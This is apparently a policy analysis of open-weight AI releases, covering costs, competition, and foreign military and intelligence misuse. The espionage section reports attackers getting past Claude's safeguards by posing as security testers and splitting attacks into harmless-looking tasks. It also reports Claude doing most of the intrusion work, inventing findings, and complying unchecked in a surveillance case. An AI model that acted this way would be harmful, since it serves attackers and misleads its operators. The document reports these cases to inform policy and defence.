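Kimi K3 costs half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it uses a lot of tokens, so running the whole set of tests cost only 29% less. The large savings came from somewhat weaker models, and the cheapest of those was closed.

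It is hard to tell how many firms build on open weights. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* reports that about 63% of companies use open models, including 89% of those that use any AI. But Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found them "far from the norm" in large companies, and an executive at the consultancy PwC told him that clients were experimenting with them rather than using them at scale. Both findings could be true, because the Linux Foundation counts any company that uses an open model anywhere in its systems. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, but notes that research specifically on the economic impact of open-weight models is limited.

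### Average users and the most dangerous one

Security planners object that figures like these leave out the user they are worried about. Suppose, for illustration, that a release is worth $1,000 a year to each of a million small firms, or $1 billion in total, and that a successful attack on the power grid would cost $10 billion. The release is worthwhile only if it adds less than ten percentage points to the yearly chance of such an attack. More satisfied users would raise that threshold, but planners can't determine from the number of satisfied users whether the release stays below it.

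Optimists usually reply that the added risk is small because a hostile service has money, staff and other models to choose from. They argue that a restriction mainly affects small firms that have none of these. How far this is true depends on how good the other models are and how soon the service could get them.

Zuckerberg replied differently in 2024, arguing that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep people who misused the models in check. This argument is reasonable when applied to criminals but weaker when applied to a hostile intelligence service, which may have a great deal of computing power of its own.

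The signers of the 2026 letter want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That would avoid restrictions based on imaginary dangers, but if only past harm counts as demonstrated, nobody would act until the first serious attack had succeeded. Amodei instead proposes testing every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The signers also endorse rigorous evaluation, so the two positions may be closer than they sound. They differ over whether a developer should be free to publish a model until somebody shows that it is dangerous.

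### Competition and concentrated power

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can sell access to it. These sellers compete on price and speed, which pushes the price toward the cost of computing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for its open-weight model R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, a closed reasoning model, according to Taboga. Much of that difference probably came from R1's efficient design, but because the weights were public, DeepSeek could not have raised its price much without losing customers to other hosts. Customers who stay with closed models can benefit too. Michele Catasta, Replit's president, told Forlini that the whole industry would welcome some "price pressure" from Chinese models.

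Zuckerberg also makes a political argument. In an interview quoted in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss. A company with the only good model could raise its prices or refuse to serve a competitor, and a government could control everyone's access by pressuring that company. When the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, customers had no copies to fall back on, whereas users of an open-weight model would have.

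Access to a model does not necessarily spread profits or control, however. Seger and colleagues had already distinguished these aims in 2023, and Taboga explains why achieving one does not guarantee the others. Customers buy a service, and publishing the weights provides only one part of it. The service also needs chips, software that connects the model to other tools, current information, and a company that will take responsibility when something fails. Companies that run popular services also collect their customers' conversations and corrections, which they can use to improve the next model.

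Kimi K3 shows how important computing power can be. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. A three-person firm would almost certainly have to rent the model from a company with a data centre. Even Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers temporarily because it could not serve them all.

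Investors seem to have expected the profits to go to companies that own more than a model. Around the announcement of Kimi K3, shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, Chinese companies that mainly develop models, fell 35% and 17%. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which develop models but also have cloud services and huge numbers of customers, fell about 1%. Other news was also moving the markets at the time, and Taboga does not treat the falls as proof of cause and effect.

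Supporters of open weights can accept most of this. A firm that runs an open model in someone else's data centre can switch hosts and keep the same model, which gives it some bargaining power. Open-source software is a precedent. Amazon and Microsoft made a great deal of money from software they did not own, but free web-server software also helped create the commercial internet and thousands of new businesses. The signers also ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, which suggests they know that weights alone are not enough.

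Open weights also come from a small number of rich companies, which is a harder problem for the argument. Taboga points out that these companies publish models for strategic reasons, unlike the volunteers who wrote much early open-source software. Nobody can take back a model that is already public, but its developer can keep the next one closed, as Meta did for a while. Open weights therefore protect users' access to current models much more than they protect users from falling behind as new ones are developed.

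### Independent research and scrutiny

The signers argue that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that many independent researchers will find more problems than one company's staff. A researcher who has the weights can study a model's internal calculations, retrain it to see what changes, and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. A customer of a hosted model mostly sees its answers, and the provider may change or retire the model during a study.

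Researchers also need a range of models to compare, and many of the strongest open ones are Chinese. Prior (2026) reported in *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI* that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said he would be "very worried" if researchers lost access to these models.

The signers compare this with open-source software, where many people inspecting the code can make it more secure. The comparison works better for finding flaws than for fixing them. A programmer who finds a mistake can usually see which lines to change, but a researcher who finds that a model will help with a cyberattack has no obvious place to start among the model's billions of numbers. Amodei thinks it "at least as likely" that openness makes safeguards harder to develop. In biology, for example, he fears that a capable model could help someone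 make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence took years.

Developers of closed models can let outside researchers look inside them, but the developers choose the researchers and set the terms. This is a strong reason to want some good open models. It is a reason to publish the most capable ones only if the research requires them. Researchers can probably use an older or smaller model to study how language models store facts, but they need the newest models to study abilities that only those models have.

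### Privacy and local control

An organisation that runs an open model can keep its data in-house, and it can also adapt the model as it likes and keep the results. The signers add that customers don't want to be locked into one provider and lose what they have built. Fitz Nowlan, who leads AI work at the software company SmartBear, mentioned to Kulp the related worry that a model supplier may later launch a product that competes with its customer's. Kulp reports that open-weight models are more popular in highly regulated industries than elsewhere.

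Regulated organisations also have reasons to prefer a closed service. Banks, hospitals and public agencies often need a supplier that documents how it handles data and accepts legal liability. Taboga notes that a model downloaded from a public website comes with no such promises. Some buyers may therefore trust a contract more than their own ability to run a model safely.

People who use open models through a marketplace or another company's servers don't get the privacy benefit either, since their requests still go to an outside company. Researchers can measure this use, but Nagle and Yue call complete measurement "nearly impossible" because nobody collects figures on models that people run privately. The privacy argument could be more important than the usage data suggest, but there is little evidence either way.

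Local use by individuals and small firms mostly depends on small models. Meta's Muse Glimmer models, released in August 2026, can run on a laptop. Meta distilled them from its larger Muse Spark, as Nolan reported. Zelikow and colleagues' presumption against release would not apply to models like these. A hospital or bank that wanted to run the strongest model on its own servers would lose more under the presumption.

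Zuckerberg has also proposed that hosted personal AI agents have a mode in which "even Meta" cannot see a user's information, although Axios notes that Meta's current policies let it train on nearly every interaction with its assistant. If such a mode works, ordinary users would get much of the privacy of a downloaded model without having to run one. But Meta would also be unable to see a hacker planning an attack, so hosted access would lose much of its security advantage.

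### What hosted access can supply

Supporters of access often defend all these benefits together, but a government can restrict model weights without restricting hosted access. The table compares what users would get from each.

| Benefit | Hosted access to a closed model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Help with everyday work | Yes; the field studies of workers and small firms used it | Yes, though most people would need a host for a large model |
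| Low prices | If developers compete or choose to charge little | Any host can undercut the others |
| Adapting the model | As far as the provider allows | Without restriction |
| Keeping data in-house | No, though a contract can limit what the provider does with it | Yes, for those who can run the model themselves |
| Studying how the model works inside | With the developer's permission | Anyone with enough computing power |
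| Continued use after the developer withdraws the model | No | Yes |

If a rule kept only the strongest weights private, individuals would still have most of the gains that field studies have measured. Researchers and organisations that can run large models themselves would lose more, and everyone would lose some protection against a provider or government that cuts them off. Restricting hosted access as well would take away the everyday help, and would need a much stronger justification.

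Customers already seem to divide their work between closed and open models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes customers using closed models for high-value tasks and open models for large volumes of lower-value work. Firms with lower-value work might be content with open models somewhat below the frontier.

### Losing users to Chinese models

Zuckerberg and many of the signers also argue that restrictions would hurt the United States. They say developers want models that are cheap and easy to adapt, and if American companies cannot supply them, developers around the world will build their products on Chinese models. In his August 2026 essay, quoted by Axios, Zuckerberg wrote that slowing American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk.

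American companies have started to use Chinese models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *扛不住了，从4.5%到46%，美企正在悄悄倒向中国AI* (2026), relayed figures from CNBC. Chinese models handled 4.5% of the tokens that U.S. companies bought through OpenRouter in the first half of 2025, and more than 30% every week from early February 2026, with a peak of 46%. In June the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, and expected to save millions of dollars within months. An OpenRouter analyst said Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

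OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price than most, since the site makes it easy to compare models and switch. On LaunchLemonade, a platform for regulated industries, Claude and ChatGPT were still the most popular. More importantly, no American law stopped companies from publishing weights during this period. Most of the leading developers kept their best models closed for their own reasons. The figures show that many customers will choose a Chinese model when no American one suits them, but not that government restrictions drove them away. A restriction would matter when an American company wanted to publish a competitive model, as Meta did in August 2026.

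According to the claim about standards, these losses will last because developers build tools around the models they use and chipmakers adapt their products to run them. Feng reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights along with software for running it efficiently, and that Alibaba and a platform built on Huawei's chips quickly added support for it. If that continues, Chinese models could help create a market for Chinese chips. This is plausible, but the evidence so far is thin. Lindy's move also somewhat weakens the claim that the losses will last, because a customer that can leave an American model so quickly could presumably leave a Chinese one too.

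Amodei doubts that market share is the right thing to worry about. He is most afraid of an authoritarian government building more powerful AI than the United States has, and does not think American businesses' use of Chinese models affects that danger. He would rather restrict China's access to chips and stop its companies from distilling American models on an industrial scale. He does not favour banning Chinese models, even though Anthropic sells competing ones. Zuckerberg does not want to restrict foreign open models either, and would instead remove obstacles for American ones, such as disadvantages in getting training data.

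The argument about Chinese competition is strongest against long delays and blanket restrictions. It is weaker against testing before release, if the test is short enough that customers don't go elsewhere. The United States might keep many of these customers without publishing its best models. The signers recommend "efficient, specialized models" for most tasks and frontier models only for the hardest ones, and OpenAI, Google and Nvidia already publish smaller open models. But to keep those customers, American companies need open models roughly as good as the Chinese ones, so they will have to publish stronger models as Chinese developers do.

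## What foreign militaries and intelligence services have done with released models

Worst-case planners and supporters of wide access disagree about how much a hostile service gains from a released model. Their claims can be partly checked against the public record, which consists of research papers from military institutes, procurement records, and operations that AI companies or governments have detected. Papers show what researchers tried, and procurement records show what officers wanted or paid for. Detected operations are the best evidence of actual use, but most of those documented in detail involve hosted models, because the companies that host them can monitor users.

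### ChatBIT

The best-known case is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work that six Chinese researchers described in a June 2024 paper. Some of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Pomfret and Pang (2024) brought the paper to wide attention that November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Meta told them that its terms prohibited any use by the PLA, but it had few ways to enforce those terms on a model that anyone could copy.

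Accounts differ on which Llama model the Chinese researchers used. Pomfret and Pang wrote "Llama 2 13B" and dated its release to February 2023, but Meta introduced the first Llama that month and Llama 2 in July. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also named Llama 2 but cited the paper that introduced the first Llama. Another version of the Reuters story, in OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, refers to "an earlier Llama 13B", and Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* refers to "Llama 13B".

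The researchers most likely used the first Llama. If so, the standard example of a foreign military exploiting open weights involves a model that Meta had not released to the general public and that leaked in 2023.

ChatBIT's measured abilities were modest. Its makers compared it with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that another team had built on Llama. According to Cheung, ChatBIT scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE, which count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. It also correctly described the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna got wrong. A model fine-tuned on military dialogue ought to do better in this comparison because its training covered the vocabulary, so the result is little guide to how ChatBIT compared with the leading models of 2024.

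Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison was a little unfair, because fine-tuning needs far less data than the original training. Meta also had an interest in playing the case down. Still, Reuters could not confirm what the tool could do.

Neither the paper nor the reporting on it showed that the PLA ever deployed ChatBIT, and the researchers did not say whether it was in service. Cheung took them to mean that it was ready for use, but Recorded Future notes that the researchers also called current language models unsuitable for direct use in open-source intelligence (intelligence drawn from public material) because the models produce fabricated information.

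A month after the Reuters story, Zelikow and colleagues wrote in their essay that the PLA "is currently using Llama 3", but they gave no source. They had shared drafts with officials in several governments, so they may have known something they could not cite. The published papers support the weaker claim that Chinese military researchers had built prototypes on older Llama models.

Cheung found other prototypes of this kind. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned defence company, used Llama 2 to help choose how an aircraft should jam enemy radar. In one simulation, this raised the jamming score by about 25% to 31%. Researchers at an institute of NORINCO, a state arms maker, explored using Llama 2 to make simulated troops react more realistically to terrain and enemy movements. These projects show that Chinese defence researchers found American open weights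 useful for experiments and were not stopped by licence terms.

### What the Chinese military buys

The PLA publishes many of its requests for proposals and contract awards, which give a broader picture than a few papers. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024 as evidence of the PLA's "priorities and ambitions". In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards to 1,560 organisations over the same two years. An award is stronger evidence than a request, because a supplier has agreed to deliver something, but the product may still not work or reach any soldiers.

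Neither dataset extends to January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1. Chinese models have since become prominent in the records. PLA-affiliated organisations mentioned DeepSeek in about a dozen tenders in 2025, according to Taiwan News's summary of a Reuters investigation. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes PLA experts who want to build DeepSeek into the army's whole chain of command, communications and intelligence. In April 2026, Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reported requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, and concluded that the PLA "is actively adopting commercially available LLMs" (large language models).

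It is harder to say how the PLA uses these models. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, judged in 2025 that the PLA was "likely" using DeepSeek's models for intelligence. It based this on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied such a tool, but warned that vendors have reason to exaggerate. In a report carried by the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the records existed, and the extent of deployment is a state secret.

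Recorded Future thinks the PLA and Chinese defence companies have very likely also built intelligence tools on foreign models from Meta, OpenAI and BigScience. BigScience, the volunteer project that made BLOOM, was a showcase of democratised AI development.

Analysts who study these records have mostly drawn conclusions about chips. Probasco and colleagues argue that relaxing export controls on chips would help the PLA, partly because it already uses language models that Chinese companies trained on American chips. The records give less support to limits on American model weights, because the recent requests in them are for Chinese models.

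### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that someone was using Claude Code, its programming assistant, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

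The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then found weaknesses, broke in and sorted through stolen data, while people approved the main steps. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, it worked for one to four hours and needed two to ten minutes of a person's attention. The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools.

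Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check all its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic inferred the estimate of 80% to 90% from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. It could see only what happened on Claude, so the estimate would leave out anything the group did beforehand or with another company's model. The campaign is good evidence that a model can do much of the work of espionage. It does not show how much additional espionage resulted, because there is no figure for how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into without AI.

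Outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic's attribution, in which the company had "high confidence", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The campaign used a closed model on Anthropic's own servers, so it is not direct evidence about open weights. Hosting the model did not prevent the attack, but it let Anthropic notice it, spend ten days tracing its extent, ban the accounts and warn affected organisations.

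### Later reports from AI companies

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Many involved foreign espionage or military work of the kind worst-case planners worry about, and the table gives four examples. Others included a weapons cell in Yemen that test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and a Russian team writing software for a drone swarm.

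| User, as Anthropic described it | Use of Claude | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group, probably the one known as Midnight Blizzard | Ran phishing and break-ins, and reworked malware whenever security products detected it | More than 20 organisations targeted, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe; mail stolen from at least eight |
| Chinese-speaking group in Hunan province | Searched security products and network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock | About 50 organisations targeted; more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month |
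| Iran-linked user | Compiled public data into targeting handbooks on U.S. naval forces | Handbooks, but no reported attack |
| Chinese defence researcher with links to the PLA's Academy of Military Science | Wrote software for choosing which radars and air-defence sites to suppress first | Twelve versions, with a default scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan |

The researcher in the last row, who had ties to the academy behind ChatBIT, was already running a model on an internal network. The researcher connected the new software to that model but still used Claude to write and improve the software. Apparently the local model could not completely replace Claude.

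Anthropic is more certain about some of these users than others. For example, it did not name an agency behind the Hunan group, two of whose members were undergraduates. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the report involved the company's strongest models, Claude Fable and the Mythos models. The report therefore can't show what a hostile service would do with the two models that the government, citing military-intelligence use, made Anthropic withdraw in June 2026.

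OpenAI has mostly described less dramatic uses. In October 2025 it reported on Korean-language operators and on Russian-language groups trying to refine malware. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) noted that such groups were adding AI to their existing tools rather than building new methods around it. Using Korean does not by itself show that an operator works for a North Korean service, and there is less public evidence on North Korea than on the other three countries.

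OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's model. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes accounts that posed as Americans and as Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. The people behind the accounts used ChatGPT to write posts and automate their work across several social networks. They also used it to polish reports on their work, which revealed some of their security precautions.

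Other companies' findings offer some confirmation. Anthropic notes that Microsoft's threat researchers had described in July 2026 how the Russian group stole data and delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi. It also cites a Google tracker of attempts to distil American models, which concerns Chinese laboratories copying models more than spies using them.

These companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its examples are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. A company may favor cases that make it look vigilant or its model look capable. But Anthropic also admits some embarrassing failures. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. Such admissions make the accounts more believable, although outsiders still can't check most of the details.

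### Why downloaded models leave little trace

A hosting provider keeps records of requests, payments and connections, and can look for patterns across many accounts. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer that publishes weights has no such records. Even if hostile services used downloaded models more than hosted ones, most public reports would probably still be about hosted ones.

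A lack of reported espionage is much weaker evidence that none occurred when a model can be downloaded than when it is hosted. As a hypothetical example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular intelligence service is using a particular model for espionage. If the model is hosted and such use has a 60% chance of being discovered within a year, a year without a report should lower the analyst's estimate to about 29%. If the service would be running downloaded weights and the chance of discovery is only 2%, a year without a report should lower the estimate only to about 49.5%.

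Anthropic's 2026 report describes a few examples of activity that providers normally miss. In one, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account interrupted the engineering but could not shut the platform down.

Two other cases came to light when Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and saving the answers to train their own models. One Moonshot customer, probably affiliated with the PLA, was analysing surveillance footage to see whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. A DeepSeek customer was working with data from a Russian agency associated with the Ministry of Defence. Both customers presumably thought they were using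 a Chinese model.

Anthropic learned about all of these users because part of their work passed through Claude. An intelligence service that runs a downloaded model on its own computers and never contacts an American provider would not appear in such a report. Careful services are the most likely to work this way, and worst-case planners worry about them most.

None of this is evidence that hostile services make heavy use of American open weights. The lack of evidence is compatible with heavy use or with hardly any. If a planner treated it as a sign of hidden use, continued lack of evidence could never weaken that belief.

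### Capable models at home

Sceptics of restriction reply that the question matters less each year, because hostile services have other good models. William Hannas, an analyst at CSET, told Reuters in 2024 that he did not see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar", because Chinese and American scientists collaborated too much for China to miss out on new developments. The case has become stronger since then. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) finds that Chinese laboratories have narrowed the gap with the best Western models despite having much less computing power. The PLA's recent requests for DeepSeek and Alibaba models also fit this argument.

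The argument also applies to countries with weaker AI industries. Iran and North Korea have no developer comparable to DeepSeek or Alibaba, but they can download the models those companies publish. The customer with the Russian defence data evidently chose a Chinese service.

One complication is that some users with a local or Chinese alternative still obtained Claude, even though Anthropic does not offer it in China or Russia. The Academy of Military Science researcher is the clearest example. People usually evade a ban only for something they consider better than what they have, so these users probably preferred Claude, but the researcher might have managed nearly as well without it.

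The Chinese models are also not wholly independent of American ones. Anthropic says Alibaba was behind more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and used the answers to help train its Qwen models. These exchanges went through hosted access to closed models, so keeping weights private would not have stopped them. The sceptics' reply is therefore a strong argument against restricting ordinary American open weights, but a weaker one against trying to stop distillation or keep the very best models from adversaries.

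### Evidence that would settle the matter

It would help to know whether any hostile service is using American open weights in real operations. The most direct proof would be a copy of the model on captured equipment or on a server that attackers had used, or testimony from someone who had worked with it. Investigators would also need a reliable way to recognise a fine-tuned version of a model such as Llama, and researchers are still developing such methods. American intelligence agencies may already have such evidence, and they could publish the number of confirmed cases and the models involved without revealing how they found out.

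Proof that a foreign service had used an American model would not show whether the model made a difference, which is the question of marginal risk. A controlled trial could test this by giving similar teams the same realistic tasks, such as sorting a large collection of intercepted messages. Some teams would use an American open model, some the best available Chinese model, and some no model. If the teams with the two models performed about equally well, publishing the American one would add little to what a hostile service could already do. If the American model saved weeks of work, that would weaken the sceptics' case.

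Meta has promised to release the Muse Spark 1.2 weights, and procurement records after the release could provide an easier test. If PLA buyers began requesting tools built on Muse Spark despite having access to DeepSeek and Qwen, that would suggest the release had given them something they lacked. If they kept requesting Chinese models, the sceptics' case would be stronger but not conclusive, because officers might, for political reasons, avoid naming an American model in a public tender.

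## Who is delayed when a model is withheld

Withholding a model delays only the people who cannot get something comparable elsewhere. Chinese military buyers can order tools built on DeepSeek or Qwen, and some foreign services have used Claude without Anthropic's permission. Engineers at a small American water company may have no similar way around a restriction, so a rule intended to slow the Chinese military could delay those engineers more.

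### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for estimating marginal risk a few months before NTIA used the idea in its report on open weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their six steps:

1. Specify who would misuse the model and how.
2. Work out how much harm those people can do without open models.
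3. Work out how well existing defences handle that harm.
4. Present evidence of what releasing the weights would add.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues found that many studies of open models skipped some of these steps. If researchers show that someone can learn from an open model how to break into a router, for instance, they still have to show that the person could not have learned it just as well with a search engine.

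These estimates go out of date. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited automated searches for software flaws as a case of low marginal risk, based on experience with earlier tools. The best models of 2026 can also write working attacks on the flaws they find, so that estimate would need to be redone.

Bengio and colleagues objected in the *International AI Safety Report* that small increases add up. Suppose each of ten releases raises the number of serious attacks by 5% over the previous level. Each increase might look acceptable, but together they raise the number by 63%. A developer deciding on the tenth release cannot undo the other nine, so the marginal increase is the right figure for that decision. A government writing a rule for all ten should look at the total.

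### Five routes to a substitute

A state that cannot get a particular model from its developer has five main ways to find a substitute.

| Route | What the state needs | What could slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Training its own model | Chips, data and skilled developers | Export controls on chips |
| Stealing weights | Hackers or an insider | Better security at AI companies |
| Distillation | A great many answers from a hosted model | Spotting and banning the accounts |
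| Buying access through an intermediary | A reseller or front company | Checks on customers' identity |
| Downloading a foreign open model | Enough computing power, or a host that rents it out | Limits on chips, though no American rule can recall the file |

China can try all five routes. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with strong models, which they release with open weights. Some routes last longer than others, because a provider can close an intermediary's account, but a state that has stolen or downloaded the weights can keep using them.

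A substitute has to be good enough for a particular job. In October 2026, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported on tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. It might satisfy a service that wanted help finding software flaws, but it might not satisfy one that wanted a model to carry out a long break-in alone.

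### How far behind open models are

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public closed model had first reached each open model's score on a general index of ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

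The lag grows between releases. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, and it rose to 93 days over the following month because no stronger open model appeared.

Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones in cyber security than in general ability. Barry and Lee's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, found that GLM-5.3 was the best open model and matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

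In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's cyber skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6.

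AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025, so the gap had narrowed by the summer of 2026. Barry and Lee's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but they used different tests and a different model, so it does not show that the gap has widened again. AISI also warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would match a large jump that closed models made in April. One of those closed models was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as the first AI model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself.

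Less than five months later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work with Anthropic, concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had "now arrived".

Published test scores may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are, because developers can train for a test they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. None of these figures shows how soon an open model would match one that its developer kept entirely private, since outsiders could not study or distil it.

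### Commey's model of delay

Commey (2026) treats the question mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* In the paper's scenario, a laboratory has finished a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and a planner who cares about everyone's welfare chooses one of four policies. Under controlled access, people can use the model only through the provider or by special permission. With a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model early and the laboratory publishes the weights later. With safeguarded open weights, the laboratory publishes the weights immediately with default safeguards, which a skilled user can remove. With minimally restricted open weights, it publishes them immediately with few safeguards.

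Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as intelligence services, will look for a substitute if they cannot get the model. Opportunistic attackers mostly attack only if a powerful model is easy to get. Defenders, the many organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software, may also look for substitutes.

Under controlled access, adversaries and defenders each find a substitute at a random time. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year, the chance that it is still without one after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*), and its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. These rates are assumptions chosen to illustrate the argument, and nobody has measured the real ones.

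When a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. Suppose an adversary's rate of 0.95 per year consists of 0.60 from foreign open releases, 0.25 from its own development, and 0.10 from theft, distillation and intermediaries combined. If American companies shut off theft, distillation and intermediaries entirely, the rate would fall to 0.85 and the average wait would rise by about six weeks, to 1.18 years.

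Immediate release gives every group the model on the first day, but by any later date some groups would have found a substitute without it. A group's gain from release at that date is the capability's value multiplied by the chance that the group would otherwise still lack it. After one year, sophisticated adversaries would have a 61% chance of having found a substitute, so release adds 39% of the capability's value for them. It adds 50% for defenders and nearly 100% for opportunists who have no substitute.

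| Time after release | Added for sophisticated adversaries | Added for defenders | Added for opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 79% | 84% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 years | 6% | 12% | Nearly 100% |

Withholding a model therefore delays defenders more than sophisticated adversaries whenever the adversaries find substitutes faster. This does not depend on picking a particular date. If future benefits are discounted at 35% a year, the rate Commey uses, controlled access deprives sophisticated adversaries of 27% of the access they could have had and defenders of 33%.

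The difference shrinks if the capability is more useful for attack. Commey's baseline gives it a value of 1.10 to adversaries and 0.95 to defenders, so a year after release adversaries have gained 0.43 and defenders 0.47. The result would reverse if defenders had the better substitutes. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release would add 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders.

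### Why a bigger gain for defenders is not enough

Society can lose from a release even when defenders gain more than spies, because opportunists gain the most. Suppose one unit of capability does as much harm in any attacker's hands as it does good in a defender's. After one year, release would add 0.50 units of good, against 0.39 units of harm from spies and 1.00 from opportunists. If opportunists were only a tenth as harmful, the total harm would be 0.49, nearly equal to the good. If they were a fifth as harmful, the total would be 0.59, and release would do more harm than good.

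That calculation leaves out the everyday benefits of releasing a model, such as cheaper software for small firms. It also leaves out losses that arise because nobody can recall published weights. And defenders benefit only once they have used the model to fix something.

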